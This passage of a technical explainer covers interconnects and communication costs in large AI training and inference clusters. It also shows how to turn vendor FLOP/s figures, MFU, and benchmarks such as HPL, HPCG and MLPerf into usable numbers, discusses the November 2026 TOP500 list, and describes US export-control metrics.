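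Pipeline parallelism sends far less data, because only the vectors at the boundaries between groups of layers move between chips. Its main drawback is idle time. The last chip sits idle until the first tokens reach it, and the first chip runs out of work before the last one finishes. Software reduces this idle time by splitting the batch into smaller pieces. With p groups of layers and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time, or 18% for 8 groups and 32 pieces.

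Expert parallelism splits the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across chips. A chip sends each token's vector to the chips that hold the experts chosen for that token, and those chips send the results back. Every chip may need to send data to every other chip, a pattern called all-to-all.

Large training runs combine several of these methods. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the communication software that Meta built for its Llama 4 models. Chips usually have to wait for tensor-parallel exchanges to finish, so these stay on the fastest links. Expert and pipeline exchanges partly overlap with arithmetic. Data-parallel exchanges carry the most data, but they can cross the slowest links because they often largely overlap with arithmetic.

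### What the quoted bandwidths count

Vendors usually quote scale-up links in bytes per second with both directions added together, and network adapters in bits per second for one direction. A chip that sends and receives at the same time can use the full one-way rate in each direction, so calculations should use the one-way figure.

| Link | Quoted figure per GPU | Directions counted | GB/s each way |
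|---|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 900 GB/s | Both | 450 |
| H800, NVLink | 400 GB/s | Both | 200 |
| Blackwell, NVLink | 1.8 TB/s | Both | 900 |
| Rubin, NVLink | 3 TB/s | Both | 1,500 |
| H100 or H800, one network adapter | 400 Gb/s | One | 50 |
| Rubin, two network links | 1.6 Tb/s | One | 200 |

NVLink is NVIDIA's scale-up network. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links, made to comply with US export rules. For Rubin's scale-out network, the write-up *Vera Rubin NVL72* lists two 800 Gb/s links per GPU, or 200 GB/s each way. NVIDIA now gives 0.45 TB/s per GPU for both directions combined, or 225 GB/s each way. PCWPlus reports that the rack total rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s in the same revision that lowered the NVLink speed. The increase equals one extra 800 Gb/s port for every four GPUs, so NVIDIA may have started counting a separate adapter used for storage. The calculations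 below use 200 GB/s.

In a Vera Rubin rack, every GPU connects to a set of NVLink switches, so any two of the 72 GPUs can communicate at full speed without passing data through a third GPU. The rack's total of 216 TB/s also counts both directions. Copper cables carry signals this fast for only a metre or two, which is the main reason the scale-up network stops at the rack.

Google connects its TPUs in a torus instead, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Each TPU v5p links directly to six neighbours, at about 90 GB/s each way per link according to *How To Scale Your Model*. Electrical cables join the chips in blocks of 64, and optical switches join the blocks. These switches use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another without reading the data. The mirrors move only between jobs, to give a job a grid of the right shape or to replace a failed block. The largest v5p grid measures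 16 by 20 by 28 chips, so Google's fast network covers 8,960 chips, compared with 72 for NVIDIA's. However, data may have to pass through many other chips to reach its destination.

The scale-out network usually runs over InfiniBand or Ethernet. Both support remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without involving its CPU. The Ethernet version is called RoCE. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report the delays that DeepSeek measured for a 64-byte message:

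| Link | Through one switch (µs) | Through several switches (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| RoCE | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| NVLink | 3.3 | – |

InfiniBand is faster than Ethernet but costs much more, and its switches typically have 64 ports, compared with 128 for Ethernet switches. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, a group of companies, published its first specification in 2025. The specification is meant to make Ethernet better suited to AI by letting the packets of one message take different paths and arrive out of order.

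### The cost of an all-reduce

The time to send a message is approximately

time = latency + bytes / bandwidth

On a 200 GB/s link with a latency of 3.7 microseconds, the latency equals the time spent transferring data when the message is 740 kB. Much smaller messages speed up mainly when latency falls, while much larger ones need more bandwidth.

Chips usually communicate in collective operations, in which a whole group takes part. Data parallelism needs an all-reduce, which adds up data from all the chips and gives each of them the total. The classic method arranges N chips in a ring:

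1. Each chip divides its gradients into N equal pieces.
2. Each chip sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers to it and passes the sum on. After N − 1 steps, every chip has the complete total for one piece. This half of the operation is a reduce-scatter.
3. The chips pass the completed pieces around the ring for another N − 1 steps, until every chip has all of them. This half is an all-gather.

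Each of the 2(N − 1) steps sends 1/N of the data, so

time = 2(N − 1) × latency + (2(N − 1)/N) × bytes / bandwidth

In a large group, each chip sends almost twice the size of the gradients, however many chips there are. For Llama 3 70B, that is 280 GB, which takes about 1.4 seconds at 200 GB/s. It takes 0.19 seconds over Rubin's NVLink, or 0.16 seconds at the speed NVIDIA advertised before the revision. Latency adds only 8 milliseconds with 1,024 chips and 3.7 microseconds per step.

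Switches can also sum the gradients. Each chip then sends its gradients once and receives the total once, which nearly halves the traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that each of the nine switch trays in a Vera Rubin rack can do 14.4 teraFLOP/s in FP8 for collective operations.

### Hiding the exchange behind arithmetic

A chip can send the gradients of one layer while it computes those of the layer before. At 40% of its BF16 peak, a Rubin GPU does 1.6 petaFLOP/s, and each token takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The GPU must therefore process about 5,300 tokens per step for the arithmetic to last as long as the 1.4-second exchange. But gradients become available only during the backward pass, which is two thirds of the arithmetic, so overlapping the whole exchange with that pass takes 8,000 tokens.

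Faster arithmetic makes this harder, because the gradients are still 16-bit numbers and take just as long to send. At 40% of the FP8 peak, the first figure rises from 5,300 to 23,000 tokens.

The number of tokens per chip limits how many chips can usefully share a batch. With 4 million tokens per step and 5,300 per chip, the limit is about 750 chips. A bigger batch raises the limit, but past some point larger batches stop improving the model in proportion to the extra computation.

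A better solution is to do most of the exchange inside the rack. The 72 GPUs first run a reduce-scatter over NVLink, which leaves each with the rack's total for 1/72 of the gradients. Each GPU then runs an all-reduce on its piece with its counterparts in other racks, and an all-gather inside the rack distributes the results. The two NVLink stages take 0.18 seconds. The stage between racks takes only 0.02 seconds, because each GPU sends 3.9 GB over the slow network instead of 280 GB. With a total of 0.2 seconds, each GPU needs fewer than 800 tokens, so over 5,000 GPUs could share the same batch. This is a strong reason to build a large scale-up network, even when the traffic between racks seems to be the problem.

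### Sharding the model

Plain data parallelism is impossible for Llama 3 70B because a full copy does not fit on one GPU. Sharded data parallelism solves this by dividing the weights, gradients and optimizer data among the chips. Before a layer runs, an all-gather assembles its weights on every chip, and each chip discards them after use. On the backward pass, the chips assemble the weights again, and a reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and sends each chip only the part it needs for its share of the update.

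The total traffic stays similar because an all-reduce already consists of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. If the chips divide only the gradients and the optimizer data, each still sends 280 GB per step. Dividing the weights too adds a second all-gather and raises the total to 420 GB, which takes 2.1 seconds at 200 GB/s. Software can spread this traffic over the whole step instead of just the backward pass, so hiding it still takes about 8,000 tokens per chip. Dividing all three across a group of 1,024 chips reduces the 1.1 TB of weights, gradients and optimizer data to about 1 GB per chip.

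Latency matters more with sharding, because the chips exchange one layer at a time. A layer of the example model has 1.7 GB of weights, which take 8.5 milliseconds to gather at 200 GB/s. Gathering them around a ring of 1,024 chips takes 1,023 steps, and a latency of 3.7 microseconds per step adds 3.8 milliseconds. Over longer distances, the total latency can exceed the transfer time.

Meta ran into this with Llama 4, whose training network spans several buildings. Latency between racks was 7 times as high as inside a rack, rising to 15 times between the large zones of a building and 30 times between buildings. If a message inside a rack takes 3.6 microseconds, as in DeepSeek's RoCE test, one between racks takes 25, and 1,023 such steps take 26 milliseconds. Meta therefore adopted an older supercomputing method called recursive doubling. Chips exchange data in pairs, and each exchange doubles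 the data a chip holds, so 1,024 chips need only ten steps. Si and colleagues found that starting with the most distant partners was fastest, because the first exchanges are the smallest and this order sends the least data over the longest links.

Meta still used a ring for the final all-reduce between groups of about 4,000 GPUs. Each group holds a complete copy of the model, sharded across its GPUs, and exchanges gradients with the other groups once per step. The exchange time depends mainly on bandwidth, and a ring limits congestion because each GPU communicates with only two others. The arrangement also lets the other groups keep training while Meta replaces a failed machine.

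### Network topologies

The most common scale-out design is the fat tree. Each switch in the lowest layer connects half its ports to chips and half to the layer above, so all the chips can send at full speed to any destination. With k ports per switch, two layers can connect k²/2 chips and three layers can connect k³/4. Port count therefore matters a lot for large clusters: 64-port switches can connect 2,048 chips with two layers and 65,536 with three, while 128-port switches can connect 8,192 and 524,288.

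Operators often save money by installing fewer links in the upper layers. Meta's network for Llama 3 had seven times as much bandwidth inside a zone as between zones, and Meta reduced the ratio to 2.8 for Llama 4. If every GPU sent data to another zone at once, each would get 36% of its normal bandwidth, up from 14%.

A rail-optimized network connects the first GPU of every server to one switch, the second GPU of every server to another, and so on. This suits the all-reduce described above, because GPUs in the same position exchange data through a single switch. To send data to a GPU in a different position on another server, software first moves it over NVLink to the GPU in that position on the sending server.

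DeepSeek went further and gave each of the eight GPUs in a server a completely separate two-layer network. Together these can connect 8 × 2,048, or 16,384, GPUs without a third layer. Zhao and colleagues compare the estimated costs:

| Topology | Chips | Switches | Cost per chip (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer fat tree | 2,048 | 96 | 4,390 |
| Eight two-layer fat trees | 16,384 | 768 | 4,390 |
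| Three-layer fat tree | 65,536 | 5,120 | 7,500 |
| Slim Fly | 32,928 | 1,568 | 4,400 |
| Dragonfly | 261,632 | 16,352 | 5,800 |

The networks differ in size, so their costs cannot be compared directly. DeepSeek also trained its V3 model on both the separate networks and an ordinary rail-optimized one. Throughput was 272.8 and 272.5 billion tokens per day, respectively, a difference within measurement error. The test used 2,048 GPUs, so it does not show how the design performs at eight times that size.

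Each group of switches in a dragonfly has direct links to every other group, so a message needs few hops even in a very large machine. But any two groups share only a few direct links. If a program sends most of its data between them, the switches have to divert some of it through a third group. Several of the largest US supercomputers, including Frontier and El Capitan, use a dragonfly built from HPE's Slingshot switches. Slingshot is based on Ethernet, and Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that Ethernet can match InfiniBand's latency. Slim Fly is a related design in which a message never passes through more than a few switches.

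A torus needs no packet switches and handles ring all-reduces well, because each chip in the ring communicates only with its neighbours. It is much worse at all-to-all traffic. On the largest TPU v5p grid, a message to a random chip travels an average of seven hops along the longest side alone. If all 8,960 chips exchanged data with one another at once, each could send at most about 26 GB/s, although its six links total 540 GB/s. Mixture-of-experts models therefore run better on a torus if each group of experts occupies a small part of it.

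### Traffic in simulations and in training

If 1,000 Rubin GPUs split the billion-cell heat simulation, each has a block of 100 by 100 by 100 cells and sends its neighbours 80 kB per face at every time step. Updating the cells takes about 0.8 microseconds. Sending all six faces takes 2.4 microseconds at 200 GB/s, and latency adds 3.7 microseconds, so the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for the network. Doubling the bandwidth would shorten the exchange by 20%, while halving the latency would shorten it by 30%.

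A larger block improves the balance, because the number of cells grows faster than the area of the faces. If every GPU had a billion cells, the update would take 0.83 milliseconds and the exchange 0.24 milliseconds. A program could then hide the exchange by updating the interior cells while the GPUs send the face data. Researchers can therefore use a big machine efficiently for a bigger problem, but often cannot use it to finish the same problem much sooner.

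Many simulations also need a global sum at each step, for example to check how close a solver is to the answer. Each chip contributes only one 8-byte number, so the time is all latency. For 16,384 chips, recursive doubling takes 14 rounds of communication, or about 52 microseconds.

In training, by contrast, thousands of chips finish the same layer at almost the same moment and start sending gigabytes. The network may be lightly loaded on average, but its performance during these bursts matters most, because a collective operation ends only when its slowest transfer does.

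Ordinary Ethernet handles a few large streams of data badly. To keep packets in order, a switch assigns each stream to one of several equivalent paths, using a fixed formula that works like a random choice. This works well for thousands of small streams. But if eight large streams each choose at random among eight links, the chance that they all choose different ones is only 0.24%. Otherwise at least two share a link and run at half speed or less, and all the chips wait for them. DeepSeek measured severe slowdowns from these collisions in all-gather and reduce-scatter operations. Adaptive routing, which spreads the packets of each stream over many paths, performed much better. Fixed routes chosen by hand also avoid collisions, but only for traffic patterns that engineers know in advance.

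Congestion also occurs when many chips send to the same destination at once, as often happens with popular experts. The packets pile up in the last switch and can delay unrelated traffic behind them. Current Ethernet switches have too few queues to keep all-to-all and all-reduce traffic apart, so Zhao and colleagues recommend separate queues for different streams.

Meta found that faster software could make congestion worse. The standard NVIDIA library copies data into a small buffer before sending it, which uses some of the GPU's arithmetic units and memory bandwidth. Meta's version sends data straight from where it is stored, and was 1.09 to 2.7 times as fast for messages between 1 and 128 MB. But it initially sent whole messages to the network at once, which filled the switches' buffers. Meta then divided messages into segments and limited how many could be in transit at the same time.

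As with memory reads, keeping a link busy requires enough data in transit to cover the delay. At 50 GB/s, a delay of 10 microseconds requires 0.5 MB and a delay of 200 microseconds requires 10 MB. Meta therefore set higher limits on data in transit for connections between zones and buildings, where delays are longer. These limits, along with better routing and switch settings, reduced the build-up in the switches to about a tenth of its level for Llama 3.

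### Latency in decode and mixture-of-experts models

Decode needs low network latency because it sends small messages very often, as Ma and Patterson point out.

If eight Rubin GPUs split Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, they can read all the weights in 0.46 milliseconds, which would allow 2,200 tokens per second for one user. But they need 160 all-reduces per token, each on a 16 kB vector. A ring takes 14 steps per all-reduce. At the NVLink latency of 3.3 microseconds that DeepSeek measured, these steps add 7.5 milliseconds per token and make eight GPUs slower than one. Inference software avoids this by having every GPU send its vector directly to the other seven and add up the results itself. This sends more data but takes only one step, so the all-reduces add 0.53 milliseconds per token and the limit is about 1,000 tokens per second. DeepSeek measured the latency from the CPU on older GPUs,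 and messages that a GPU sends by itself may be faster.

Mixture-of-experts models also need bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues calculate a limit for DeepSeek-V3 with one expert on each GPU and 32 tokens per GPU at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as 7,000 8-bit numbers and comes back as 16-bit numbers, which takes

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s = 121 µs

The software alternates between two groups of tokens, so one computes while the other communicates. With two exchanges of this length in each of 61 layers, generating a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. On a rack of Blackwell GPUs, with 900 GB/s each way, the same exchange takes 6.7 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

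This calculation leaves out latency, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Latency hardly matters when the transfer takes 121 microseconds. When the transfer takes 6.7 microseconds, though, adding 3.3 microseconds each for sending and returning the tokens would roughly double the total time and halve the limit to about 610 tokens per second. Rubin's faster links would cut the transfer to 4 microseconds, so latency would account for most of the remaining time.

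DeepSeek also changed the model to suit its network. Its H800 GPUs could send about 160 GB/s within a server in practice but only 40 GB/s between servers. DeepSeek divided V3's 256 experts among eight servers and allowed each token to use experts on at most four of them. Each token crosses the slower network once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the GPUs that hold its experts. This at least halves the traffic between servers for a token whose eight experts would otherwise be on eight different servers. The forwarding occupied up to 20 of the 132 SMs on each GPU. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the limited bandwidth.

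Software overhead can exceed the transfer time for small messages. Traditionally, a GPU notifies the CPU when data is ready, and the CPU instructs the network adapter to send it. DeepSeek lets the GPU instruct the adapter directly. Meta's inference software also lost time by sending mostly padding. It records a sequence of GPU operations in advance to save launch time, and the recording had to fix each message's size for the worst case, before the model had chosen its experts. Meta's new version reads the actual sizes from GPU memory just before sending. With this and other changes, decode for Llama 4 Maverick took 15% to 80% less time, depending on the setup.

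Hardware designers are also starting to address the problem. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's MTIA 300 accelerator, which has its network hardware in the same package as the processor. Separate engines run the collective operations, so communication does not take arithmetic units away from the model. Ma and Patterson also suggest storing small incoming messages in on-chip SRAM instead of DRAM. More radically, they propose that an inference program could use an earlier result when a message is late, as long as the answers remain good enough.

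### How network problems appear in step times

Exposed communication is the part of an exchange that does not overlap with arithmetic. It appears on a profiler's timeline as gaps at the same points in every step, where the arithmetic units wait for data. It also makes additional chips less useful. With the 1.4-second all-reduce and 8,000 tokens per GPU, a step takes 2.1 seconds, including 1.4 for the backward pass. Doubling the number of GPUs halves the arithmetic for each and cuts the forward pass to 0.35 seconds, but the exchange still takes 1.4 seconds. The step therefore takes 1.75 seconds, only 17% less with twice the hardware.

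DeepSeek's measurements for V3 show a well-hidden network. A step took 19.9 seconds on 2,048 GPUs:

| Part of the step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes interleaved | 13.95 |
| Forward and backward passes run separately | 3.60 |
| Idle time in the pipeline | 2.06 |
| Optimizer | 0.29 |

Each GPU processed about 31,000 tokens per step, which left plenty of arithmetic to overlap with communication. The idle time comes from the pipeline schedule, so a faster network would not remove most of it. The breakdown does not show how much waiting remained in the interleaved part.

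For Llama 4, Meta's communication software shortened training steps by up to 12% compared with NVIDIA's standard library. In the worst case, communication that didn't overlap with arithmetic and the slowdown that copying caused in the arithmetic must therefore together have taken up at least 12% of the step with NVIDIA's library.

Congestion is less regular. The same collective operation takes much longer in some steps than in others, or slows down when another job starts. Comparing the operation's time with the calculated minimum helps to identify congestion. If the 1.4-second all-reduce sometimes takes 2.8 seconds, two streams may be sharing a link.

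A straggler is a chip or server that is slower than the rest. Every chip has to wait for the last one, so delays that are rare on a single server become common across a large group. If each server has a 0.1% chance of a delay in any step, a job with 1,000 servers has a 63% chance of at least one delay per step. In a profiler, stragglers are easy to mistake for a slow network, because most chips appear to spend a long time in the all-reduce. The straggler spends the least time there because the others are already waiting when it arrives, so comparing when each chip enters the operation reveals the cause.

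Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied five months of records from a training cluster at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They estimated how much stragglers slowed each job by simulating it with all workers running at normal speed and comparing the simulated time with the actual time. Some stragglers had causes other than faulty hardware. A chip can also fall behind because it receives longer texts than the others and has more attention to compute. Distributing the texts more evenly would help in that case, but replacing the server would not.

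## Reading specifications, benchmarks and rankings

A vendor's headline figure can be far higher than the rate at which a machine does useful work. Most of the gap comes from choices about what to count, and a reader can correct for them with a few divisions.

### From a headline figure to a usable one

NVIDIA advertises its DGX B200 server at 144 petaFLOP/s for inference. To find what one GPU can do when it trains a model in BF16:

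1. The figure covers a server with eight GPUs, so each has 18 petaFLOP/s.
2. It assumes sparse matrices. The dense rate is half as high, or 9 petaFLOP/s.
3. It applies to FP4. BF16 runs at a quarter of that rate, or 2.25 petaFLOP/s.
4. It is a peak rate. If training reaches 40% of the peak, the GPU sustains 0.9 petaFLOP/s.

The whole server therefore sustains about 7 petaFLOP/s, a twentieth of the headline figure.

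**Sparse rates** apply to matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores only the other two weights and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. Trained language models contain few zeros, so developers would have to set half the weights to zero and usually train the model further to recover its accuracy. Few do this, so the dense rate is the right one for most purposes. Datasheets often mention sparsity only in a footnote, and halving the sparse rate doesn't always give the dense rate. For the B300 server, NVIDIA lists 144 petaFLOP/s in sparse FP4 and 108 in dense FP4.

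Some chips have two FP64 rates, so readers need to check which one applies to their workload. The H100 does 34 teraFLOP/s on its vector units and 67 on its matrix units. A dense matrix product can run at the higher rate, but a grid update can run only at the lower one.

Link speeds also need converting to the same basis. The same DGX B200 server has 14.4 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and one 400 Gb/s network adapter per GPU. The NVLink figure covers eight GPUs and both directions, so each GPU can send 900 GB/s over NVLink and 50 GB/s over the network, a ratio of 18. Converting only the units would give a ratio of 288.

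Memory totals can also combine memory of very different speeds. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has about 21 TB of HBM, and its CPUs have another 54 TB of much slower memory. A combined figure of 75 TB would be correct, but decode would run at full speed only for data in the 21 TB of HBM.

### An FP8 peak and an FP64 score

When Google announced its Ironwood TPU in April 2025, it said that a full group of 9,216 chips provided 42.5 exaFLOP/s, more than 24 times as much as El Capitan, then the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking. Google was comparing Ironwood's peak rate in FP8 with El Capitan's measured rate in FP64, which was about 1.7 exaFLOP/s at the time.

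A fair comparison uses the same number format and the same kind of rate for both systems. El Capitan uses AMD MI300A chips, which combine a CPU and GPU. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists the machine with 11.34 million cores. The Next Platform (2025) points out that the ranking counts both CPU cores and the GPU's blocks of arithmetic units. Each MI300A has 252 of these in total, so the entry covers 45,000 chips. AMD lists a dense FP8 peak of 1.96 petaFLOP/s per chip, which comes to 88 exaFLOP/s for the machine. El Capitan therefore has about twice the FP8 peak of the Ironwood group, rather than a twenty-fourth of it.

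Even the corrected ratio compares only arithmetic. How fast each machine would train a model also depends on its memory, links and software. In addition, Google can use several groups of TPUs for one job.

### Model FLOP utilization

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a machine's peak arithmetic rate that goes into the operations a model's training requires. Google researchers introduced it in 2022 with a language model called PaLM. For a dense model with N parameters,

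MFU = (6 × N × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak rate per chip)

Suppose 1,024 H100s train Llama 3 70B in BF16 and take 4.2 seconds for a step of 4 million tokens. Each token requires 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the step requires 1.68 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the machine does 400 petaFLOP/s of useful work. Its dense peak is 1,024 × 990 teraFLOP/s, or 1,014 petaFLOP/s. The MFU is the ratio of these two rates, 39%. At this speed, a run of 15 trillion tokens would take 182 days.

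Other ways of counting give quite different percentages for the same run:

- Dividing by the sparse peak would give 20%.
- Many programs save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass. Counting that extra work gives 53%, a figure called hardware FLOP utilization.
- Counting the comparisons between tokens, for texts of 8,192 tokens, raises the MFU to about 45%. Software that skips comparisons with later tokens does only half of that extra work.

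Training can get faster even as MFU falls. If switching to FP8 shortened the step to 3 seconds, training would be 40% faster, but the MFU would fall to 28% because the FP8 peak is twice as high. MFU is most useful for comparing runs of similar models on the same chip in the same format.

MFU is a poor measure of decode. The Rubin GPU that serves 162 users at 10,800 tokens per second has an MFU of only 9% in FP8, even though that example assumes it uses all its memory bandwidth. Engineers can instead calculate bandwidth utilization, which is the number of bytes the model has to read per second divided by the memory bandwidth. If a single user's token takes 12 ms when the minimum is 3.7 ms, bandwidth utilization is 31%.

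### What the benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Task | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | Solving a dense system of equations in FP64 | FP64 matrix arithmetic | Memory bandwidth, short formats |
| HPCG | Solving a sparse system of equations in FP64 | Memory bandwidth | Matrix arithmetic, short formats |
| HPL-MxP | Solving a dense system, mostly in short formats | Matrix arithmetic in short formats | Memory bandwidth |
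| MLPerf | Training or running specific neural networks | The whole machine and its software | Simulations, long training runs |

**HPL** solves n equations with n unknowns by elimination, which takes about (2/3)n³ operations. The score is the number of operations divided by the time. Operators choose n and usually make it large enough that the matrix fills most of the memory, because the arithmetic then outweighs the communication.

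In the run that put it at the top of the ranking, the Chinese machine LineShine solved a system of n = 37,647,359 linear equations, according to the list data published by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026). The matrix took up 11.3 petabytes, and solving the system took 3.6 × 10²² operations, or roughly 3 million for each byte of the matrix. At the measured rate, this took about four and a half hours.

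With such a high ratio, HPL hardly needs fast main memory. LineShine has 45,360 processors, so each held about 250 GB of the matrix. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) reports only 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory per processor, so most of the matrix must have been in slower memory. The machine still reached 80% of its FP64 peak.

**HPCG** models heat flow or a similar process on a three-dimensional grid, where each cell interacts with up to 26 neighbours. It stores these connections as a sparse matrix and improves an approximate solution step by step. Each step reads the whole matrix from memory and computes sums across the whole machine, so performance depends on both memory bandwidth and network latency.

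CHIE-4, a machine that SoftBank built from NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, shows how closely HPCG scores follow memory bandwidth. Its core count implies 4,088 GPUs, so its score in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) equals 0.92 teraFLOP/s per GPU. A B200 has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and a sparse matrix allows at most 0.17 FLOP per byte, which limits each GPU to 1.33 teraFLOP/s. The GPUs therefore reached about 70% of this limit, but only 2% of their FP64 arithmetic peak.

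**HPL-MxP** solves the same kind of dense system of linear equations as HPL, but does most of the arithmetic in low-precision formats and corrects the answer to FP64 accuracy by iterative refinement. The score is HPL's operation count divided by the run time, so it gives the speed at which a machine would have to run HPL to finish in the same time. El Capitan scores 16.7 exaFLOP/s, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), or 9.2 times its HPL result. LineShine's score is only 3.6 times its HPL result, which TOP500 attributes to its CPU-only design.

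HPL-MxP is the closest of the three equation-solving benchmarks to the matrix products in training. But its equations are easier to solve than many in real simulations, and its score is a poor guide to decode performance, because a machine with slow memory can still score well.

**MLPerf** comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Its training tests measure how long a machine takes to train a given model to a set quality, which makes them harder to game than a FLOP/s figure. If a low-precision number format speeds up each step but the model needs more steps, the measured time includes both effects.

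The inference tests measure output within limits on response time. One of the 2025 tests used Llama 2 70B and allowed 450 ms for the first token and 40 ms for each later one. Because of these limits, a server can't raise its score by handling so many users at once that responses become too slow.

MLPerf results depend heavily on software, and vendors put a lot of effort into tuning it for the benchmark's models. A customer with a different model may not see the same speed. The largest training submissions finish within minutes, so they provide little information about hardware failures over several months. Dividing a result by the number of chips can also be misleading, because a bigger group of chips usually spends more of its time communicating.

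### The November 2026 TOP500

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by HPL score every June and November. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the list in June 2026 and kept first place in November with 2.198 exaFLOP/s. It is 22% faster on HPL than El Capitan but uses 42% more power.

LineShine uses 304-core LX2 CPUs and no accelerators. Cozma gives the LX2's FP64 peak as 60.3 teraFLOP/s, nearly twice that of Rubin's vector units. 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that US export controls had kept the Shenzhen centre from using American GPUs.

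The machine also leads on HPCG, but with only 22.00 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of its HPL score. That is normal for a large supercomputer:

| System | HPL (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
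| CHIE-4 (Japan) | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

Fugaku, a 2020 machine, ranks ninth on HPL but third on HPCG because its designers gave it a lot of memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic rate. Fugaku is probably better than Aurora for the sparse simulations that HPCG resembles, even though Aurora's HPL score is more than twice as high.

El Capitan is twice as fast as LineShine on HPL-MxP, so LineShine's first place does not mean that China has the best machine for AI. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result reflected China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI.

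Only 27 systems on the November TOP500 list were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded by a wide margin. The top ten did not change. The combined HPL score of all 500 systems rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s (ServerNews, *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом*, 2026). Of the 500 systems, 291 have accelerators, up from 275 in June.

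The organizers attribute this to growth moving to "AI factories" and from capability systems to capacity systems, according to the trade publication Network World, which 翁 cites. A capability system runs one very large problem, while a capacity system handles many jobs or users at once. Spending on AI hardware supports the claim about AI factories. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's installed AI computing power equals more than 15 million H100s. Microsoft's Eagle cluster, still seventh in the ranking, has 14,400 H100s, about a thousandth of that.

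The list can't show how much of the slowdown comes from operators building fewer supercomputers and how much from operators not submitting them. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts only 18 Chinese systems on the list, and China probably has more that would qualify.

Many large AI clusters are missing from HPL rankings because submission is voluntary and most owners have little reason to take part. Preparing a good HPL run takes engineers' time, and the run occupies the whole machine for hours when it could be training a model or serving customers. Competitors can also learn from a published entry how many chips a company has. The Next Platform notes that some operators run HPL only to find faults in a new machine and never submit the result.

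Many AI clusters would also score badly on HPL. A cluster of 100,000 B300s has a peak of 130 petaFLOP/s on its FP64 units. Even if it reached that peak, it would rank behind CHIE-4, which has 4,088 of the older B200s and ranked 21st in June. Lockwood, who has worked on both kinds of machine, points out that companies didn't design these systems to run HPL.

The ranking is also losing importance among supercomputer users. In *SC'25 recap* (2025), an account of the field's main annual conference, Lockwood writes that 2025 was the first year the top HPL number did not seem to dominate the conversation. New publicly funded machines increasingly have to serve AI as well as simulation, and one FP64 score is a poor guide to how well they do both.

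### El Capitan and AI clusters in two formats

Eagle and CHIE-4 are among the few AI clusters with published HPL scores, so they can be compared with El Capitan in both FP64 and BF16. The BF16 figures are dense peaks, calculated from the number of chips.

| System | Accelerators | FP64, measured on HPL (exaFLOP/s) | BF16 peak (exaFLOP/s) | BF16 peak divided by HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 45,000 MI300A | 1.81 | 44 | 24 |
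| Eagle | 14,400 H100 | 0.56 | 14 | 25 |
| CHIE-4 | 4,088 B200 | 0.14 | 9.2 | 68 |

El Capitan leads Eagle by about the same factor in both formats, because AMD and NVIDIA both gave that generation of chips high FP64 throughput. On HPL, each of Eagle's GPUs averaged 39 teraFLOP/s, more than the GPU's vector units can deliver, so the matrix units must have done much of the arithmetic. El Capitan's lead over CHIE-4 does vary by format, from 13 times as fast in FP64 to less than 5 times as fast in BF16.

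With newer chips, two machines can rank in one order by FP64 and the opposite order by BF16. The planned Japanese cluster of 27,500 Rubin GPUs will have an FP64 vector peak of 0.91 exaFLOP/s, half of El Capitan's measured score. Its BF16 peak will be 110 exaFLOP/s, 2.5 times El Capitan's.

### How US export rules measure chips

Export rules need a number that separates restricted hardware from the rest, and US regulators have had to change theirs as AI chips moved away from FP64. The older measure, adjusted peak performance, applies to whole computers:

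APP = sum over all processors of W × R

R is a processor's peak rate in teraFLOP/s for numbers of 64 bits or more. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which the rules define by the number and length of their vector registers, and 0.3 for all others. By 2024 the control threshold was 70 weighted teraFLOP/s.

At the lower weight, a server with eight H100s scores 0.3 × 8 × 67, or 161. A server with eight B300s has more than twice the BF16 rate but scores only 3, so this measure alone would leave one of the most powerful AI servers uncontrolled.

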